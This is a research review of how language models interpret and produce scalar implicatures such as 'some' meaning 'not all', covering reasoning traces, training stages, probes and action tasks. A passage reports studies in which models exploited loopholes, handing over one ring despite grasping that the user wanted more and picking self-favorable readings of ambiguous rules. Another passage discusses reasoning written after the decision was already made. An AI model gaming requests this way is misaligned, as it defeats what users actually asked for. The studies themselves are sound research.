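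### Interrupting the reasoning

To find out when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues let a model write a complete reasoning trace and then cut the trace at different points. For example, they kept the first 128 tokens, marked the reasoning as finished, and made the model answer from that fragment.

Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with an empty reasoning trace, 52.0% after the first 128 tokens of its own reasoning, and 1.1% by the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's rate only fell, mostly after the first 128 tokens. Kou and colleagues call this pattern "entertain, then cancel", although no speaker withdraws the implicature.

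In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some", at least one early cut produced the pragmatic answer and the complete trace produced the literal one. Another 31.4% gave the literal answer at every cut. The first figure somewhat overstates the pattern because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough for a trace to count. If each cut had an independent 13% chance of producing a pragmatic answer, about 67% of traces would contain at least one. But chance can't explain the average curve, which rises well above 13% before it falls.

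The method classifies traces by the answers they produce, not by their content, so it doesn't show that the model considered the implicature, which is what "entertain" suggests. In one trace, the model might infer that the speaker probably means "not all" and then reject this because "some" is compatible with "all", while in another it might discuss only logic. If both traces produced a pragmatic answer when cut early, Kou and colleagues would classify them the same way. The model might also have favored the pragmatic answer before it began reasoning, since it often gave that answer with no trace at all.

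The two traces would provide quite different evidence about informativeness, because in the first the model can derive the implicature but rejects it, whereas the second may involve no reasoning about the speaker. To distinguish them, researchers would have to read the traces and code any reasoning about the speaker's choice of words. Kou and colleagues looked for expressions such as "technically" and "strictly speaking", which they had predicted would come just before the change, but these preceded it in only 20.6% of the traces that changed.

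Forced answers show what the model does when someone interrupts it, and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't reveal a hidden interpretation. In one example, the model evaluates the sentence "Some elephants are mammals". The trace begins with an argument that the sentence describes the facts well and ends just as the model starts to consider whether the answer is "no". The forced answer is "yes", so it doesn't simply repeat the last thing the model wrote.

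### Is the literal answer a mistake?

"Some of the students passed" allows both readings, so a model that chooses the literal one hasn't made an error. Kou and colleagues accept this, but they also write that the models "override what the speaker meant". That is hard to establish from an isolated sentence, with no context to show why the speaker said it or whether "all" would have been relevant.

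Careful Gricean reasoning could also lead to the answer "no" on their main question, which is about what the speaker believes. A speaker who has met only a few of the teenagers may have no belief about all of them. A model that reached "no" this way would be making an ignorance inference, but it would receive the same score as one that had simply translated "some" into "at least one".

Stories that vary what the speaker knows can separate these explanations. Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. A panel of annotators considered 24 of these. They found "some" misleading in all 12 where the speaker had checked every object, and fine in all 12 where the speaker had checked only some.

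Most models made little use of information about what the speaker knew. After full reasoning, Qwen3-32B drew the implicature only 4.2 points more often when the speaker knew everything. The model may have ignored the speaker's knowledge, but the gap would also be small if it read nearly every "some" literally, because it would then rarely draw the implicature at all.

The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. At low effort, it drew the implicature 84 points more often when the speaker had checked everything than when the speaker had not. A fixed rule linking "some" to "not all" can't produce this gap, because both kinds of scenario contain the same word. The gap is therefore much better evidence of sensitivity to the speaker's knowledge than a high score on isolated sentences. At high effort it fell to 62.5 points, whereas the theory that implicatures take effort predicts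 growth.

What a model reasons about also matters. Kou and colleagues started some reasoning traces with a sentence about what the speaker intended to convey. Qwen3.5-9B then chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 44.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% after ordinary reasoning and 39.7% without reasoning. A sentence of the same length about careful thinking raised the rate to only 11.5%. In Qwen3-8B, however, the sentence about intentions raised the rate from zero to 12.8%, and one about strict logic raised it almost as much, to 9.0%.

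These results suggest that models often treat the question as a logic exercise when they are given time to reason. Training could plausibly explain this, because much of the training for reasoning models is on mathematics and code, where "some" means "at least one". Testing that explanation would require an experiment that changed the training.

### Predictions that failed and a possible remedy

Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main experiments, and several failed. They count the main prediction, that reasoning would weaken scalar implicatures, as only partly supported. It held for "some" and "or", but when they combined all the IMPPRES scalar items, Qwen3-14B's pragmatic rate rose by 0.5 points with reasoning. They found no support for the idea that reasoning would make small models more literal and large ones more pragmatic. A long stretch of irrelevant text before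 the question had no consistent effect, although in some experiments people draw fewer scalar implicatures when distracted by a memory task. The team did not run a planned test comparing models with people scale by scale.

Four preregistered remedies also failed. A fifth, which they developed later and describe as exploratory, takes the model's answer after the first 128 tokens of reasoning whenever the question is about what someone who says a sentence with "some" or "or" believes. On new sentences, this raised the rate of pragmatic answers from 1.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B, and from 2.2% to 8.1% for a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

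The remedy preserves accuracy on questions about literal meaning only because it isn't applied to them. Using it also requires knowing in advance which kind of question is being asked. Switching off the reasoning might work as well, since Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 38.8% of the time without reasoning in the main experiment.

### Comparing stages of training

Developers usually train a base model further in several stages. The model first learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns to favor the better of two answers (preference tuning). Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Some developers publish the model after each stage, so Kou and colleagues could measure how often each version chose the pragmatic reading of "some" without reasoning.

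| Model family | Stage | Pragmatic reading of "some" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Base model | 75.6% |
| | After fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 39.7% |
| | After preference tuning | 53.8% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 32.1% |
| OLMo-3, no fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.2% |
| Tülu-3 | After fine-tuning | 46.2% |
| | After preference tuning | 14.1% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 14.1% |

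Kou and colleagues predicted that the literal reading would appear with reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3, however, the rate of pragmatic readings fell most at an earlier stage, when the model was trained on reasoning traces. In Tülu-3, it fell most during preference tuning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the OLMo-3 base model did not lower the rate, which rose to 94.9% in a version trained on a mixture of tasks. In the OLMo-3 model that had already gone through the other stages, the rate fell from 53.8% to 32.1% during reinforcement learning.

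Training on reasoning traces doesn't always make a model more literal. A Qwen2.5 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces chose the pragmatic reading 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for its base model. The effect must therefore depend on the particular traces or on how each model responds to the test.

These comparisons are correlational. Two successive versions of a model differ in the content and style of their training data, the format of the answers, and much else. All the versions received the same four examples before each question, but training may have changed how they use them. To show that reasoning traces cause the literal reading, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on sets of traces that differ only in how words like "some" are interpreted.

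Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, found that models got better at explaining speakers' choices at the same stages. They gave models a question, such as "Are you going to the gym?", and two replies. In this example, one speaker admits to having been lazy lately, and the other replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The models explained what each speaker meant and why someone might prefer that reply to the other. GPT-4.1 then compared the explanations with reference answers that people had checked.

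GPT-4.1 preferred the explanations of the preference-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3 model to those of the fine-tuned version in 68% of comparisons. Between the same two stages, the model's pragmatic reading of "some" fell by 32 points in Kou and colleagues' test. A model can evidently get better at discussing a speaker's options while becoming less likely to draw a standard conclusion from them. But some of the improvement may be in the writing, since preference tuning teaches models to produce answers that judges like.

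### Training a model to consider alternatives

A controlled training experiment offers better evidence about cause. In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to consider what a speaker would have said if they had meant something else. A model first wrote practice questions about implied meanings and discarded the weaker half. It then answered the rest with instructions to compare the speaker's words with plausible alternatives. Park and colleagues removed those instructions and trained the model on its successful answers, so that it would learn to make the comparison unprompted. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct interpretations.

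A second version went through the same process with general instructions to reason about implied meaning. Averaged over three tests, the version that considered alternatives improved Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 5.5 points, and the general version improved it by 3.0. Most of the difference came from a test of expressions that refer to one thing by naming something related to it, as when a waiter calls a customer "the ham sandwich". Understanding these expressions has little to do with how much a speaker says. On a broader test of implied meanings, the two versions differed by only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error.

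Kou and colleagues tested the smaller *PragReST* model on their own sentences. After full reasoning, it chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 19.2% of the time, whereas the original Qwen3-8B never did. For "or", the figures were 21.2% and 1.0%. Training can therefore change how a model uses its reasoning time, so that reasoning removes less of the implicature. Even so, the trained model chose the pragmatic reading less often than the original model did when answering immediately (29.5% for "some" and 37.4% for "or").

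The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason more like Grice's hearer, but not that models do so without such training. It would also be worth testing the trained model on cases where the speaker has marked only half of the exam papers. If the model compared "some" with "all" but ignored what the speaker knew, it would have learned only part of the procedure.

### Looking inside models

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. One method is activation steering, which adds something to these numbers and measures the effect. In the study of 121 scales described earlier, Cho shifted sentences with "some" towards "not all" by adding a multiple, α, of this difference:

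v = h("Not all pets …") − h("All pets …")

A large enough α almost has to bring the sentence closer to "not all" than to "all". If the activations for the "all" and "not all" versions are about equally long as vectors, the sentence is closer to "not all" when h("Some pets …") · v is positive. Adding αv increases this quantity by α|v|², whatever the model has learned about implicature. Cho used one direction for all the scales, but the same argument applies if the scales' individual directions are similar, which they probably are because the "not all" versions nearly always add a negation. The direction could therefore represent "not" rather than what speakers imply.

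Cho also changed the activations after extracting them from the model, so the model never used the changed activations to produce an answer. An experiment on interpretation would change them while the model was reading "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and then ask it whether all pets do. It would also need a comparison direction that added negation without the implicature.

Another method is to train a probe, a small program that learns to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer, from the model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with forced answers and with the judgements of another model that read the trace. On fairly easy general-knowledge questions, probes and forced answers could often identify the final answer long before it was clear from the trace. On difficult science questions, all three methods improved gradually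 as the reasoning went on.

A probe could therefore test whether Qwen3-8B first considers "not all" and then rejects it. If a probe predicted the literal answer after 128 tokens while forced answers were still pragmatic, the interruption might have caused the early pragmatic answers. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers were less accurate relative to probes in smaller models, perhaps because the prompt that forces an answer is unlike text the model would write itself.

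A model may also settle on the literal reading before it writes its reasons for rejecting "not all". Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. A probe could sometimes predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers steered the activations towards the opposite choice, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new choice. If interpretation works similarly, the reasoning a model writes to explain why "some" allows "all" may not be what led it to the literal answer.

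Probes can also mislead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed models just before they mentioned a wrong answer in their reasoning. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the answer the model was about to mention 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. A probe that finds "not all" halfway through a trace may therefore have found only that the model is about to write those words. The result did not hold in Qwen3-8B, where, with a different task and probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the next one mentioned.

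*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activations recorded after the reasoning may contain information copied from the model's own explanation. Finding the implicature there with a probe wouldn't show that it was present before the reasoning.

A probe may even learn the inference by itself. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity Pragmatics* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) mentions earlier work by Schuster and colleagues, who trained a small neural network to infer "not all" from "some". A sufficiently powerful probe could do the same with any activations that record which words are in the sentence.

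### Finding a representation of alternatives

To show that a model represents "all" as something the speaker could have said, researchers would have to find activations that change when the speaker's options change, even if the sentence stays the same.

Suppose a teacher reports exam results by choosing "some" on a form. One form offers "none", "some" and "all", and the other offers only "none" and "some". A probe trained to tell the two situations apart might just detect the word "all" in the description of the form, so the story with the second form should include "all" somewhere irrelevant, for example in a remark that all the teachers had lunch. Researchers should also take the activations before the model starts to reason in writing, and test the probe on scales it didn't see in training, such as "warm" and "hot".

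Even a successful probe would show only that the information is present. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing models' internal workings, describes two ways to test whether a model uses that information. Researchers can replace part of the activations with a different value while keeping everything else fixed, or remove that part and see what the model can no longer do.

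Removing the suspected representation of "all" should make the model less likely to infer that some students failed. The model should still recognize that "all passed" entails "some passed". If it doesn't, the experiment has only damaged its knowledge of the words. Adding the representation to the story with the shorter form should make the model more likely to infer "not all" if the teacher has marked every paper, but not if half are still unmarked.

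In the example of Mary at the restaurant, the alternative is to say nothing, so a probe has no unspoken word to detect. But the model would still have to compare what David said with what he could have left out. If changing the same part of the activations affected both the inference from "some" and the inference from "She ate there!", that would be much stronger evidence of a general expectation that speakers are informative than success on either inference alone.

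## Tasks in which models must speak or act

A model can infer what a speaker means and still act on the literal words. Questions about a sentence cannot reveal this, so some researchers have had models carry out requests by handing over objects or building with blocks. Others have made the model the speaker, in which case expecting speech to be informative should affect what it mentions or omits.

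### Giving away one ring

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models that they controlled a robotic system and had a supply of objects, such as gold rings. The models had to keep as many objects as possible but also give them away on request. A user then asked for "some of your gold rings", and the model said how many it would give and why.

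The researchers counted giving away no rings as a refusal, exactly one as a loophole, and more than one as compliance. One ring meets the request if "some" means "at least one", but a user who wanted a single ring could have asked for one, so the user probably wants more. This inference contrasts "some" with "one" rather than with "all", and the plural "rings" also suggests more than one. The scoring does not test the inference from "some" to "not all", since a model that gave away all ten of its rings would count as complying.

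To check that the models understood the request, Choi and colleagues asked them separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one. This question left out the goal of keeping objects.

| | Answered that the user wanted more than one | What the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | One object in 318 of 480 trials |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | One object, however many it had |
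| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | More than one, but generally no more when it had a larger supply |
| GPT-4o | 100% | More when it had a larger supply |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | More when it had a larger supply, but less than proportionally |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 34% | More when it had a larger supply |

Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one object even though they could evidently infer what the user wanted, so an inability to interpret "some" does not explain their actions. The smallest DeepSeek model usually answered that the user wanted one object but tended to give more. Someone who saw only the actions would have concluded that the DeepSeek model understood the request better than Llama did.

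The check shows that Llama could infer the user's wish when asked, but not that it did so while deciding what to give. In the reasoning example that Choi and colleagues print, Llama calls "some" ambiguous and chooses the smallest possible quantity because it has to keep as many pencils as possible. It doesn't mention that the user probably wants more than one. Llama may have derived the intended meaning and set it aside, or it may have considered only which numbers the word allows.

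The instruction to keep as much as possible also favored the loophole, so giving one ring may show only which of two conflicting instructions the model prioritized. Giving two would have satisfied the user's likely meaning and left the model with almost as much, but the scoring does not distinguish this compromise from handing over thousands.

A control with the opposite goal would help show whether a model chooses the reading that suits its goal. Such a model would give one ring when it has to keep rings and many when it has to get rid of them. Choi and colleagues included a similar reversal in a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule. Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.8, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.7 and GPT-4o 55.3, which shows that they sometimes chose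 the more favorable reading. Llama 3.1 70B, which had often given away a single object, scored 51.4, not reliably above 50.

The models also chose what to do in 36 stories that Bridgers and colleagues wrote for research on people. In one, someone asks a worker to fill the printer with "some paper", and the worker can fill it, add a single sheet or refuse. According to Choi and colleagues, people's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate, but the models' choices did not consistently depend on this. In the main experiment, the price and number of objects also made no difference to the use of loopholes.

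Checking whether the model understood the request matters even more in these stories. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose the loophole in some of them, but when asked what the other person wanted, it picked full compliance only 45% of the time and the loophole 41%. It may have interpreted the request as meaning a few sheets of paper. Llama 3.1 70B picked full compliance 92% of the time, so its loophole choices are much less likely to come from misunderstanding.

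### Learning that a speaker is unreliable

A listener who can distinguish literal meaning from inferred meaning should be able to stop trusting the inference while still trusting the words. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a building game on a grid. One speaker, Pia, leaves out the color or number of blocks only when the builder can recover it from context. If she asks for three blue blocks and then "two blocks" beside them, she wants two more blue ones. The other speaker, Lisa, leaves out the same kinds of detail, but the obvious guess about what she left out is often wrong.

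Like a scalar implicature, this inference depends on what the speaker could have said. A cooperative speaker who wanted a different color would have named it. In judgement tests such as ImplicatureX, a follow-up sentence cancels the inference. Builders in this game instead have to learn from their mistakes that Lisa's omissions mean little.

Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left something out. The obvious inference was correct for 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the builder saw the structure that the speaker had intended. In one experiment, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In another, they could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5.

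Under these rules, following an inference that is correct with probability p earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking earns 5, so asking is better when p is below 0.75. The table gives the total for each speaker's 12 incomplete instructions, assuming that the builder makes no other mistakes.

| | Pia | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the inference | 120 | −40 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 |

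A builder that already knew both speakers would never question Pia and always question Lisa, and would score 180 points. Always questioning both would score 120, and never questioning either would score 80. A real builder would score somewhat less than 180 because it has to find out what Lisa is like.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the inference with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
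| Followed the inference with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Confidence lower with Lisa by | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Questions to Pia, per session | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa, per session | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were allowed | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

All three models drew the inference without any examples. They lost confidence only in Lisa's incomplete instructions, not her complete ones, which suggests that they distinguished what she said from what they had inferred. This difference was larger for GPT-5.1 than for the other two models, and larger still for people.

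Yet GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions when it could. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, even though Pia's omissions were always safe to fill in. Bila and colleagues conclude that the models could judge which speaker was unreliable but did not use this knowledge when they acted. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini also changed what they built for Lisa in the rating experiment, which counts as acting. But they did not ask questions selectively.

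There is also less evidence on questions than on confidence. The researchers ran 30 sessions per model for the ratings, but the averages and the total of 168 questions imply only four sessions per model for the version with questions. Claude asked Lisa 38 questions and Pia 34, which is too few to distinguish a small adjustment from no adjustment.

Half of the participants asked no questions. The other half asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. They lost no points for asking, but they never received an answer. The comparison with the models would be fairer if people played for the same points.

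### When "some" is the polite choice

In production experiments, researchers give the model the facts and ask it to choose the words. For a speaker who cares only about being informative, "some" is a poor choice when "all" or "most" is true. A considerate speaker may choose it anyway to spare someone's feelings, as when a guest tells a host that some people disliked the dinner.

In *When Do LLMs Say “Some”?*, Mandarin speakers completed sentences with one of seven quantifiers. In each situation, all or most of a group had done something, and the truth was either embarrassing or neutral. The speakers then rated vague statements with "some" and fully informative statements. When the truth was embarrassing, they used and accepted "some" more often and were much less willing to accept the fully informative statements.

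Like people, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o generally treated embarrassment as a reason to be vague, but they did not reliably rate the blunt statement lower. A model may have learned that "some" is acceptable in delicate situations without treating the listener's embarrassment as a reason to avoid saying "all". Still, the three models were not following a rule that "some" is wrong whenever a stronger word is true.

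DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, came closest to the human pattern, though the improvement was modest. But in *Entertain, then Cancel*, reasoning mostly made models more likely to interpret isolated sentences literally. The results could differ because a social situation gives a model something to reason about besides logic. DeepSeek-R1's different training may also have contributed.

### Saying more than the listener needs

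Speakers who follow the quantity maxim should also avoid unnecessary detail. In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that process both images and text do this. The models described a marked object in a photograph so that another person could pick it out. Human judges then looked for the object in the unmarked photograph and, if they found it, indicated which words had helped.

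| | Judges found the object | Words that did not help |
|---|---|---|
| People, writing | 89.3% | 7.3% |
| People, speaking | 92.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief | 51.7% | 52.8% |

GPT-4o's descriptions were much longer than people's but were less effective in helping judges find the right object. Using GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions, judges found the object 83% of the time when it was the only one of its kind in the photograph, but only 48% of the time when there were several. For example, people described a fire truck as the one "farthest from the camera", while one model's description included the fact that firefighters typically use such vehicles for rescue operations and firefighting.

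That remark about firefighters is informationally redundant, because anyone who knows what a fire truck is could infer it. Most of the unhelpful words are probably not redundant in this sense. A listener cannot infer that a truck has a white roof, even if that detail does not help them find the truck. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether a model selects relevant details, and only partly whether it avoids stating the obvious.

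Telling GPT-4o to be brief removed many unnecessary words but also some useful ones. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) instead trains the describing model on estimates of where a listener looks while searching. This could give the model information about how a description guides the search as well as whether the listener succeeds.

Chatbots also say more than they need to in ordinary answers. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote the shortest adequate reply to each of 304 simple prompts and counted the extra characters in replies from 76 models. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 answered only "Jupiter", while several newer models added its diameter and other facts. GPT-3.5 scored lowest overall, at about 23 extra characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation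 with release date was only 0.21.

The user could not have inferred Jupiter's diameter, so the longer answers are over-informative but not redundant. Borisov and colleagues also did not ask people the same questions. Few people would answer every question in one word, so the shortest adequate reply is a stricter standard than people follow in conversation.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that models use a narrower range of phrases than human writers and argues that their text therefore expresses fewer ideas. But repeated phrases are weak evidence of redundant content, because a writer can begin ten sentences with "one of the most" and say something new in each.

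Recent models can have the opposite fault. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied features that make sentences hard to process, such as rare word combinations and stacks of nouns. All nine recent models they examined used more rare word combinations than human writers. Most also left out the optional "that" in phrases like "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" more often than did paraphrases made by translating the models' sentences into Japanese and back.

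Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards compact text. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn event descriptions into sentences and penalized it for length. When they left out a second penalty that kept the model close to its original behavior, it omitted "that" more than 98% of the time in the two trained constructions where the word is optional. People are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict. The model also dropped "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, but it came to favor shorter wording in only one of four unrelated kinds of phrasing.

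Sentence length is separate from the choice of what to mention, so a model can drop every optional "that" and still tell the user about Jupiter's diameter. Training can affect both without teaching the model anything about what listeners know. Clark and colleagues note that training on human feedback has tended to reward longer answers, so a model trained this way may be wordy simply because longer answers scored higher.

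### Can a wordy speaker expect others to be brief?

A system that often states the obvious could still detect when someone else does. The listener in the RSA model needs assumptions about how the speaker talks, but these need not match how the listener talks. A teacher who repeats every instruction to a class may still wonder why a friend mentioned that Mary ate at a restaurant.

The two habits would be connected if a language model assumed that everyone talks as it does. Rees and colleagues found that people infer less from a trivial remark when the speaker is talkative. The RSA model likewise predicts little or no atypicality inference when remarks take the speaker almost no effort. A wordy language model that assumed David was equally wordy would have little reason to conclude that Mary seldom eats out.

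People are known to choose pronouns in ways that don't fully match how they interpret them. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in some language models, especially larger ones, though the result depended on the wording of the prompt. How well a model speaks is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it interprets, and vice versa. Models that process images can have trouble with both. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that interpreting color descriptions in context was still a major challenge for them.

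To test whether a model expects speech to be informative, researchers would have to vary what the listener already knows. They could ask a model to write David's message to Sally about Mary's visit to a restaurant, once when both know that Mary always eats at restaurants and once when both know that she rarely does. A wordy model might often mention the meal in both cases, but it should do so more often in the second. The same model could then read David's remark that Mary ate, without knowing her habits, and estimate how often she eats at restaurants.

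If the model adjusted only its messages, it might have the expectation as a speaker without applying it as a listener. It could also have simply learned a pattern from text, since stories about people who rarely eat out probably mention it when they do. If the model adjusted only its estimate, it might have the expectation but not show it in its messages because it has learned to prefer long answers.
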